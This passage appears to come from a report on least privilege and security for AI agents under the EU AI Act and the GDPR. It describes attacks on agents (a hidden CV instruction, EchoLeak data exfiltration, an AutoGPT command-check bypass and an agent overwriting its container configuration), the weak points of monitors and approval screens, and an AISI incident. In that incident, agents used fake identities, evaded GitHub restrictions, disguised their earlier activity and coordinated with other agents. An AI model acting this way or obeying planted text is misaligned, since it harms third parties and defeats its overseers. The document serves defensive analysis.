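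Attackers can cause harm without giving an agent instructions. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes prompt injection from attacks that supply false data. An invented forklift licence could raise a job applicant's score, and a false account number on an invoice could misdirect a payment that a finance agent has permission to make.

### Does enforcement outside the model close the gap?

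Kim and colleagues surveyed 128 papers from 2023 to October 2025. Nannini and colleagues conclude from this survey that current defences stop individual failures, but not harm done through permissions an agent legitimately holds, or a compromise that spreads from one tool to the next. They add that enforcement outside the model is designed to stop both.

Kim and colleagues describe weaknesses that suggest the same conclusion, though they do not put their findings in those terms. In ordinary software, programming languages and access controls regulate where data can go, but in an agent, anything the model reads can influence anything it produces, including the next tool call. One failure can therefore set off another, even though each step may look harmless on its own. For example, text on a web page can mislead the model into calling a tool that sends private data to the attacker.

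They also examined six open-source agents, three for coding and three for web browsing. None tracked how untrusted data influenced the agent's actions. All six kept logs, but none automatically searched them for suspicious patterns. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) likewise finds no single defence that is robust in every respect, though it cautions that companies may have better protection than the research literature suggests.

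Whether enforcement outside the model closes the gap depends on whether the task needs the permission that causes the harm.

| Type of harm | Example | What software outside the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of an unneeded permission | The agent deletes applications | Prevent it, by withholding the permission |
| Spread through an unneeded connection | Text from a CV reaches the session that sends email | Prevent it, by passing on only reference numbers |
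| Harmful combination of needed permissions | The agent reads CVs and copies their contents into an invitation | Prevent it, if a developer has foreseen the combination |
| Misuse of a single needed permission | The agent gives a manipulated CV the top score | Limit the size of the effect |

Nannini and colleagues' claim holds for the first two rows. Their example of an email summariser that can also delete messages belongs in the first row. The permission to delete is legitimate in that someone granted it, but the task never required it. The claim does not hold for the manipulated ranking, because removing the permission to save scores would defeat the agent's purpose.

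### Permissions that leak only in combination

Some permissions fall between these two cases because a task needs them but they become dangerous together. For example, an agent can leak private files only if it can both read them and send data out.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", says such a leak requires three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents the leak.

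EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, had all three ingredients. Kim and colleagues describe how a malicious document in a company email could cause the assistant to send sensitive data to an attacker's server without any action by the user. The assistant needed to read email and company files to do its job, so the weakness lay in how these abilities worked together.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

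- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates externally.

If a task requires all three, the agent should not work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must find another reliable way to validate them. Willison's third ingredient was only communication, but Meta's version adds any change to a system, so it also applies to attacks that delete records or spend money.

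Meta's main example is an email assistant that receives spam containing an instruction to forward the user's inbox. The developer can let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, keep it away from private data, or let it send only mail that goes to trusted recipients or that the user has approved. Each restriction stops the leak, but the first makes the assistant useless for mail from strangers and the second makes it useless for the user's real inbox, so most developers would probably choose the third.

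The recruitment agent has all three properties if it scores CVs and sends invitations in one session. Moving the invitations to a second session is not quite enough, because saving a score also changes stored data. Suppose the developer therefore gives each CV its own session, with no access to other applicants' files or any other sensitive system. The only private data in that session is what the applicant supplied, so the agent arguably has only two of the properties. This protects other people's data well, but the hidden line in the applicant's CV can still raise his score.

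This is an example of an objection Willison raised in *New prompt injection papers*. Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change something as "safe", but he pointed out that this combination can cause harm even without access to private data. He added that an exception for that pair would fix the problem but spoil the rule's simplicity.

Meta now says only that the rule avoids the most severe consequences of prompt injection. It lists misinformation in an agent's response among the less serious ones, which the rule does not address. That ranking is sensible for an email assistant. It suits recruitment less well, because wrongly assessing a person is one of the main harms that led the legislature to classify recruitment systems as high-risk.

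The rule also depends on sessions being separate. Many agents keep a memory from one session to the next, and Kim and colleagues count poisoning that memory as a separate attack. A numerical score can't hold a hidden instruction, but if the recruitment agent is allowed to save a written comment beside each score, an instruction could end up in the comment and reach the session that sends email.

The rule also does not limit excessive permissions. An agent that only answers employees' questions from the personnel files and reads nothing written by outsiders would satisfy the rule even if any employee could ask about any colleague. Meta therefore calls the rule a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute for it.

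### Rules about sequences of actions

The rule of two is based on what an agent could do in a session, but it is more precise to check what the agent has already done. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that many violations depend on a sequence of steps, which they call a path. Reading a database is harmless, but reading one and then emailing an outsider may be a leak, which can't be detected by checking either step alone.

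They define a policy as a function

π(*a*, *h*, *s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

The function takes the agent *a*, the history *h* of its completed steps, its proposed next step *s*, and a record Σ that all the organisation's agents share, and outputs the probability that *s* would violate the policy. The same inputs must always give the same output, so that an auditor can later reproduce each decision. A program called a policy engine evaluates the function before the step happens, then lets the step through, pauses it for a person's approval, or blocks it and ends the task.

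Kaptein and colleagues treat ordinary access control as a special case in which the output is 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list and 1 if it is not, regardless of what happened earlier. This understates what a good check on each call can do, since software can also examine an email's recipient or a payment's amount. But their point about history still holds, because even such a check returns the same result whether or not the agent has just read a confidential file.

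One of their policies is meant to prevent leaks. Someone labels each data source with a sensitivity level. If the next step would send data outside, the policy returns the highest level the agent has encountered so far, divided by the top of the scale. Otherwise it returns 0. With invented levels on a scale of 10, the policy would treat the recruitment agent like this:

| Proposed step | Highest sensitivity so far | Output of the policy |
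|---|---|---|
| Read the job advertisement (level 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Read a CV (level 8) | 1 | 0 |
| Save a score | 8 | 0 |
| Email an applicant | 8 | 0.8 |

If the agent had sent the same email before it read the CV, the output would have been 0.1.

The policy is crude because its output depends on what the agent has read, not on what the message contains. A harmless invitation and an email full of other applicants' details both get 0.8. The employer has to review every invitation, accept the risk, or send invitations from a session that has read no CVs. Kim and colleagues describe the same difficulty in systems that attach security labels to data. The labels spread through the agent's work until the agent can hardly do anything, unless someone devises safe rules for removing them.

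Agents working together may breach a restriction even when each stays within its own permissions. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a bank that must keep its advisers on company deals separate from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Information may have crossed the barrier between the two departments, but a policy engine can detect this only if it has a shared record of what both agents have done.

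An engine usually applies many policies at once. It combines their outputs into a single figure,

*v* = 1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − πⱼ)

Kaptein and colleagues interpret *v* as the probability that the step violates at least one policy. Strictly, this is correct only if the violations are independent, and violations of policies about the same email rarely are. Small outputs also add up. Ten policies that each return 0.05 give 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, so the engine might block an email even though every policy returned a low value.

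The policies' outputs are also not yet real probabilities. A policy that returns 0.8 should be right about 80% of the time, but checking this requires many recorded paths that people have judged to be violations or not. Kyvvu, a company where Kaptein and Khan work, is developing such an engine and for now treats the outputs as indicators of severity. The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't measure how many leaks these policies would stop.

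Even a perfectly calibrated engine would miss the manipulated ranking, because the agent reads the CV and then saves a number, just as it does for an honest score. Kaptein and colleagues' policy against prompt injection requires the agent to check for personal data before it acts on any. The recruitment agent's check would find personal data, since every CV contains some, but the hidden line would still reach the model.

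### Errors and attacks on the enforcement software

A limit outside the model protects only as well as its developers understood the problem. AutoGPT, a widely used open-source agent, had a list of permitted commands. The check worked as written, but it compared only the first word of each line with the list, so a line that began with a permitted command could also run a forbidden one. Kim and colleagues point out that the model might write such a line even without an attacker, because a complicated task seems to call for several commands at once.

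Defences can also weaken each other. In one example from Kim and colleagues, a filter that cleans up text removes safety instructions that a later check depends on. A provider would have to test the defences together to notice this. Kim and colleagues add that complex settings lead even technically skilled users to grant more access than they intended.

Kaptein and colleagues recommend that, before a new policy is allowed to block anything, it should run in a mode that only records what it would have done, and the results should be compared with a representative sample of the agent's past work. This is a good way to find rules that refuse legitimate tasks, but it is less useful for finding rules that allow too much, since past work may not contain the attack a rule is supposed to stop. The provider of the recruitment agent would also need to submit calls the software should refuse, such as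 an invitation to someone who never applied.

Attackers can target the enforcement software itself. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a compromised policy engine could approve prohibited actions, which makes its security part of the robustness that Article 15 requires. An attacker who controls the engine could lift the restrictions on every agent in the organisation, rather than only misuse the permissions of one. The engine's records are also valuable to attackers because they may contain the sensitive data that the policies protect.

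Access limits do not reliably restrain an agent that can edit them. AutoGPT ran in a container, which separates a program from the rest of the computer, but the file that configured the container was not protected against changes. A malicious web page could lead the agent to overwrite the file, and the attacker could then take over the host computer the next time AutoGPT started. The developers later made the file read-only. Anderson's 1972 requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof covers this case.

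An engine can also become unavailable. The organisation must then choose between stopping its agents and letting them run without checks. Kaptein and colleagues think stopping is the only acceptable default where the law requires the checks. If an employer follows this advice, a fault or attack that disables this one program will halt its recruitment until someone repairs the program.

### Approvals that people give without reading

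The rule of two and the policy engine both leave the hardest decisions to a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that comes from constantly clicking "approve". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of requests, compared with 93% in the company's earlier figures.

Most of an agent's requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. A better test is to include dangerous requests and count how many of them people refuse. In a test of this kind by Anthropic, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, according to the website Hyrax. They stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

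The fall during a session suggests that repetition is part of the problem, but it cannot be the only cause, since the testers missed more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands even at the start. Many people may not understand what a command will do. Kim and colleagues similarly criticize approval requests in general, which often assume knowledge of security that users do not have.

Most Claude Code subscriptions now leave these decisions by default to a classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous ones. Anthropic used these results to explain the change. The classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic is promoting the feature, so it has an interest in this comparison. The figure is also weak evidence of how the classifier would perform against an attacker who keeps rewording a command until it is accepted. Even so, human approval is a weak final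 safeguard if a person stops only one dangerous command in seven.

Hyrax also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented before starting work. People apparently read a plan, which comes once and describes the whole task, more carefully than a stream of single commands, though they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the approach. The finding supports having the recruitment agent show the recruiter the complete shortlist and all five invitations together, instead of asking her about each email.

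The recruiter would still find it hard to detect a manipulated ranking from the shortlist. The instruction is in white text, so she sees an ordinary CV. She may notice that the applicant in first place has little experience, but she is unlikely to open the CV of the applicant in sixth place, who should have been shortlisted. To find that error, she would have to read a sample of the lower-ranked CVs and score them without seeing the agent's scores.

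The reviewer's screen may also be unreliable. Kim and colleagues describe another vulnerability in AutoGPT that let a web page change the text on the operator's screen and hide what the agent was doing. The operator might read the request carefully and still approve a different action. An approval screen should therefore take its contents from the tool call itself, and never from text that the agent has collected or written.

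### Access wider than its purpose

Access limits also fail when they allow more than the people who set them intended. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests what advanced models can do, set agents a security challenge on simulated networks and ran it 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which an agent took unsanctioned action on the internet, directed at real people and organisations.

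Investigators counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of a sustained effort by one agent. In the most serious case, that agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

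AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools for the challenge, so they did not have to break out of their sandbox to get online. Nobody had told them not to use the access for anything else. They had no authority to deceive strangers online, but no software stopped them from doing so. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the same distinction between access and authority for companies: a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there.

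The test conditions were unusual. AISI had switched off the model developers' misuse filters, which the public cannot do. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the challenge appear unsolvable within the permitted scope. But agents behaved the same way in other runs where they had everything they needed. AISI does not yet know how likely this behavior is elsewhere, or to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise.

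The incident nonetheless weakens an assumption behind many access controls. In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues considered it reasonable to assume that current agents do not plan their steps to evade the rules that govern them. In July, one of AISI's agents got around some of GitHub's network restrictions, and when someone publicly questioned its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The agent was not dealing with a policy engine, so this is not direct evidence against the assumption, but it does suggest that a provider should test limits against an agent that is actively looking for a way around them.

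Separating the runs did not fully isolate them. One agent left public messages and instructions on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Any outside service that several sessions can read and write may connect them in this way, even if each session has its own sandbox and credentials.

The agents' behavior began on 25 July, but AISI's security team did not notice it until 28 July, when general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The team then stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had not been monitoring the agents' actions in real time, and is now adding real-time monitoring that can block actions outside the scope of a test.

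AISI is also building more detailed network controls into these tests and will require a justification for internet access instead of granting it by default. If the network rules had allowed downloads from a few named sources and blocked everything else, the agents could have fetched their tools without being able to contact anyone. That would have been ordinary least privilege, because the challenge did not require them to write to strangers. A recruitment agent must write to strangers, so its provider can restrict whom it contacts and what it sends but cannot remove the permission.

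## Who must set the limits, and how can compliance be shown?

Article 15 makes the provider of a high-risk agent responsible for its cybersecurity, but the provider rarely controls everything the agent can reach. For example, a software company may design a recruitment agent to read the CVs for one vacancy at a time, and an employer may then connect it through an administrator's account that opens every personnel file. The provider must write instructions for use, and the employer must follow them. An employer that changes the agent enough becomes its provider and takes over this responsibility. For most agents covered by Annex III, no outside body checks compliance before launch, so the provider's own records are the main evidence of it.

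### Who controls an agent's access

| Party | What it controls for the recruitment agent | Main duty regarding the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | How well the model resists hidden instructions, and any tools on the maker's own servers | Give the provider the information and help set out in a written agreement |
| Agent's provider | The tool list, the check on each call and the scopes the agent requests | Meet Article 15 and write the instructions for use |
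| Employer, as deployer | The accounts, folders and users it connects | Follow the instructions, oversee the agent and keep its logs |
| Mail or database service | The scopes it offers and its own access control | Same as the model maker's, if it supplies the provider |

Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body, points out that a model maker's compliance work does not cover an agent that another company builds on the model.

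The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* requires anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. A calendar company might, for example, promise to announce changes to its scopes. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms for suppliers of tools and services, which could include clauses on credentials.

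These agreements leave gaps. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model, so a provider that uses a free and open-source connector has to examine the code on its own. The provider may also have no contract with the employer's mail company, because the employer chose that service before it bought the agent. In that case, only the employer can ask for a narrower scope.

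Experts from 13 countries who contributed to a 2026 scientific exchange on AI safety in Singapore divided responsibility more broadly. They included least privilege among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, and assigned responsibility to developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects because none of these can make an agent secure alone. This division matches how access works in practice better than Article 15 does, and it includes the open-source projects that Article 25 mostly exempts. But it is only advice, and an authority enforcing a law needs to know whom to hold responsible. For the design of a high-risk agent, the AI Act makes the provider responsible.

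### What the instructions for use should contain

Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers instructions for use. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, the level of cybersecurity the provider has tested, the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it, the measures for human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. The article does not require a list of permissions.

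A provider can hardly describe an agent's cybersecurity without specifying what the agent may access, though. If it tested the recruitment agent with a credential for 80 CVs, the results are little evidence of how secure the agent is when it can open all 3,000. In useful instructions, the provider would therefore tell the employer to create a separate account for the agent, limit that account to open vacancies, keep the personnel database disconnected and set the mail service to reject attachments from the account.

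An administrator in a hurry may ignore a manual, just as a model may ignore a written rule. Where possible, the provider should therefore build the limit into the product, for instance by having the installation program request only narrow scopes and reject any credential that covers more. The provider also cannot use the manual to pass on its own duty. If the agent needs full rights to a mailbox in order to work, a warning in the manual does not make that design appropriate to the risks.

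### Does unneeded access already breach Article 26?

Guda and colleagues argue that a deployer breaches Article 26 as soon as its agent has access to tools beyond those covered by the agent's instructions for use, even if nobody attacks the agent. They rely on Article 26(1), which requires deployers of high-risk systems to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the systems according to the instructions.

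Article 26(1) requires measures that ensure correct use, so the employer can fail in this duty even if the agent has never opened the payroll database and so has not yet been used contrary to its instructions. Guda and colleagues are probably right if the employer connects the agent to payroll when the instructions forbid it, or when they give a complete list of permitted connections and payroll is not on it.

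Their argument is much weaker when the instructions are vague. If the provider writes only that the agent needs access to applicants' data, an employer that connects all 3,000 CVs has followed the instructions. If the provider calls for full mailbox rights, an employer can violate least privilege by following the instructions. Under Article 26, the employer is therefore bound by whatever limits the provider has written down, and has little to breach if there are none.

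The case behind the argument, that of a US lender whose agents checked customers' identities, does not test it. The lender apparently had the agents built for its own use. Under the AI Act, a company that does this is normally both the provider and the deployer, so the lender would have written the instructions it then broke. If its agents were high-risk, Article 15 would be the more direct basis for a complaint about their permissions.

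### When a new tool requires a new assessment

Adding a tool can be a substantial modification of the system, which has larger consequences than a breach of the instructions. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. If someone other than the provider made the change, Article 25 makes that person or company the new provider.

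| Change to the recruitment agent | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The employer connects a calendar that the provider listed and tested | No, because the provider planned for it |
| The employer adds read access to a list of public holidays | Probably not, even if nobody planned it, because it hardly affects security |
| The provider adds a tool that can email any text or file to any address | Probably, because a hidden instruction could now send CVs to outsiders |
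| An administrator widens the credential from one vacancy to all 40 | Probably, unless the provider assessed the wider scope |
| The employer uses the agent to choose staff for redundancy | Yes, if the provider assessed it only for recruitment |

The administrator's case is the most doubtful. The definition covers a change to "an AI system", and an employer could argue that a credential belongs to its own database rather than to the agent. On that view, widening the credential would at most breach Article 26. Treating the credential as part of the agent fits Article 15 better, because the credential determines what a successful attack can do. But it would also mean that a company could take on all of a provider's duties by changing one setting, possibly without noticing.

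An ordinary agent can become high-risk in a similar way. In an example from AAIF, a company connects a document summariser to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. Article 25 would make that company the provider of a high-risk system, even if it wrote no code.

Since the Digital Omnibus, Article 25 has specified how the original provider must help a new one. Where relevant, the original provider must supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. These duties do not apply if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Makers of general office agents have an obvious reason to include this restriction in their terms, and a company that ignores it may have to assess software it cannot inspect.

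A provider could avoid repeated assessments by defining in advance the largest set of tools and scopes that any customer may use, testing the agent with all of them, and treating later changes within that set as foreseen. However, providers might declare a very broad set for convenience. That would undermine least privilege unless they have to justify and test every permission in the set and each customer starts with only the permissions it needs.

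In June, the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and supply-chain responsibilities, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE. Until these are published, a provider would be wise to record, each time it gives an agent a new tool or wider scope, whether its original assessment covered the change and why the agent still complies.

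### How a provider assesses its own agent

Under Article 43, most systems listed in Annex III, including those for recruitment and credit scoring, go through internal control. The provider does the assessment itself:

1. It verifies that its quality management system meets the requirements of Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to decide whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, including Article 15.
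3. It verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after launch match the documentation.

The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, and so do agents covered by product laws that require one, as is the case for many medical devices.

No independent party therefore has to check a recruitment agent's permissions before it goes on sale. A national authority may check them later, because Article 16, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires the provider to demonstrate conformity when the authority makes a reasoned request. Such a request is most likely after a complaint or an incident, and a general statement that the agent follows least privilege will not persuade the authority.

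Guda and colleagues describe what an auditor would want to see: evidence that the agent could not have exceeded its mandate, in addition to a record of what it did. The draft cybersecurity standard prEN 18282 has clauses on testing and documentation, but a provider can assemble the evidence without waiting for it. For the recruitment agent, part of the file might look like this:

| Permission | Reason | Call that must fail | What the log records | Remaining risk |
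|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the CVs for one vacancy | The agent scores them | A request for a CV from another vacancy | Recruiter, agent, vacancy and CV number | Hidden text may raise its author's score |
| Send a fixed invitation to an applicant | The agent arranges interviews | An outside address, an attachment or added text | Recruiter, agent, recipient and approval | The agent may invite the wrong applicant |
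| Delete applications: not granted | No task needs it | A deletion request with the agent's credential | The refused request and who was using the agent | An administrator may later widen the credential |

Each row starts with an inventory of the agent's permissions, including any that nobody meant to give it. The provider should compile this inventory from the agent's credentials rather than its tool list, because a credential often permits operations for which the agent has no tool.

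Testers should send the forbidden calls directly to the enforcement point, using the agent's own credential. If they only ask the agent to delete an application and the model declines, the test doesn't show whether the database would have blocked the deletion. The provider could supply these tests with the product, so that each employer can run them on its own accounts after installation and after every change. The tests also need some legitimate calls, because a broken connection would refuse every call and so pass a test that contained only forbidden ones.

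### Logs as evidence

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Guda and colleagues explain that the logs must help identify risks, support the provider's monitoring after launch and let deployers monitor the system in use. Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months. A log that records the agent's deletions under the recruiter's name is of little use for these purposes, although Article 12 does not expressly require separate identities for the user and the agent.

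AAIF recommends recording what the agent requested, what happened, and which versions of the model and the policy were in force at the time. If the log contained only requests, a reader could conclude that the agent deleted 40 applications when the database had refused every attempt.

Missing log entries are harder to detect than wrong ones. Guda and colleagues propose a procedure in which the software numbers the events in each case, so a deleted entry leaves a gap. If the record is incomplete, the case goes to a person before the software saves any decision. But an action that bypasses the tool layer never gets a number, so it leaves no gap. An employer can look for such actions by checking whether every access under the agent's credential in the applicant database's own log has a matching entry in the agent's log.

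The last column of the table matters because Article 9 lets a provider put a high-risk system on the market with some remaining risk if it judges that risk acceptable. For the manipulated score, the provider would have to record how often hidden text succeeded in its tests, what the employer should do about it (such as blind scoring of a sample of lower-ranked CVs), and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. An authority may disagree with that judgement, but it can see from the record what the provider knew when it decided.

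### Data protection law already applies

An employer has a legal duty to limit its agent's access even before December 2027. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to almost any organisation in the EU that handles personal data by computer, whether or not it uses a high-risk system. It limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, a principle known as data minimisation, and requires data protection by design and by default, which extends to how accessible the data are. These duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For a recruitment agent, that is normally the employer.

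If the agent needs 80 CVs for a task but reads 3,000, the employer has to justify the agent reading the other 2,920. The case is less clear if the agent could have read the extra CVs but did not, because data minimisation mainly concerns the data an organisation uses. The duties on default accessibility and security are then a better basis for an objection.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has applied these rules to agents in detail. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (February 2026), it calls least privilege the basic principle for managing agents' identities and permissions. It recommends that extra permissions expire, that credentials be short-lived, and that agents delegate privileges to each other only in predefined cases. It also warns that an organisation may violate data minimisation if it does not control which tools an agent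 can call, how often, and with which arguments.

In one of the AEPD's examples, a person or an agent needs to find out whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. They could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that employee. Both methods give the same answer, but downloading the list also exposes everyone else's data. An employer could apply this to the recruitment agent by replacing a tool that opens personnel files with one that answers a single question, such as whether an internal applicant has a valid forklift licence.

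The AEPD goes further than Meta on the rule of two, presenting it as a minimum that organisations must never go below. It also rejects the idea that human supervisors can make up for a badly designed system, because the controller remains responsible for choosing and configuring the agent.

A detailed log of an agent's actions also records how each recruiter works and which applicants she looked at. The AEPD suggests recording only what traceability and security require, replacing names with pseudonyms and setting expiry dates. An employer with a high-risk agent must still keep the agent's logs for six months, so it should log a CV's reference number but not its text.

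The document describes itself as an introduction, and most of its measures are suggestions that depend on the risk. Authorities in other countries apply the same regulation but may interpret it differently. The GDPR covers only personal data, so it does not limit an agent's power to spend a company's money or delete its software.

Even so, the AEPD has already acted in a case very close to the recruitment agent. In September 2026, it sent a formal warning to a company that was considering, but not yet using, an AI tool to score CVs for hiring and internal moves (*La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA*, 2026). It told the company to adopt appropriate technical and organisational measures, assess the risks to applicants and staff and, if those risks could be high, carry out a full impact assessment first. To follow this advice, a company has to consider the tool's access more than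 a year before Article 15 applies to the tool.

In October, the AEPD published advice for the public, which Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026) reported on the 27th. The AEPD's *Asistentes y agentes de IA* tells users to give an agent the minimum access, such as one folder or calendar instead of a whole account, and to let it read but require their approval before it changes or deletes anything. It advises against permanent authorisations unless really necessary. It adds that writing limits in a prompt guides the agent but does not replace permissions and confirmations. The AEPD considers the best protection against hidden instructions to be limiting what a deceived agent can do.

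Users can follow this advice only if the product lets them. *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026) lists what the AEPD expects providers to offer, including understandable permissions, an activity history and an immediate stop. Employees should use only agents that their organisation has authorised, so an employer has to make these choices before its staff connect anything. Hennis works for a company that sells AI compliance courses, but the list gives employers reasonable questions to ask before buying an agent.

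### What companies do now

Many companies are far from able to produce such evidence. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said their organisations now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Although 84% claimed they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. An organisation without that ability would struggle to show what its recruitment agent had done and could not rule out that the agent had used a permission it should not have had.

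Three-quarters of the surveyed organisations had experienced at least one security problem or warning sign involving AI in the past year. About a quarter said an agent had connected to a system without security approval, and similar shares said an agent had accessed data it should not have seen or taken an action nobody had approved. Most respondents agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat. But when asked to name their two main controls, only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, making it the least common choice.

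That ranking may exaggerate how much access control is neglected, because one of the most popular answers, containment outside the AI, overlaps with it. The figures are respondents' own estimates, and "warning sign" is a broad category. Illumio, whose vice-president comments on the results, probably sponsored the survey. It sells security software that restricts connections between systems, so it benefits if readers conclude that agents have too much access.

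The vice-president, Raghu Nandakumara, offers a plausible reason for the gap. Companies find it hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do and don't want to interrupt its useful work, so they postpone setting limits until they understand the agent better, then rarely return to them. He also told Zorz that "the vendor is never the answer" when an agent causes harm, because the organisation that switched it on is accountable. For high-risk agents in the EU, that will be only partly true. The employer will answer for the accounts it connects, but the vendor is usually the provider, and under Article 15 it will be responsible for an agent that needs more access than its task requires.
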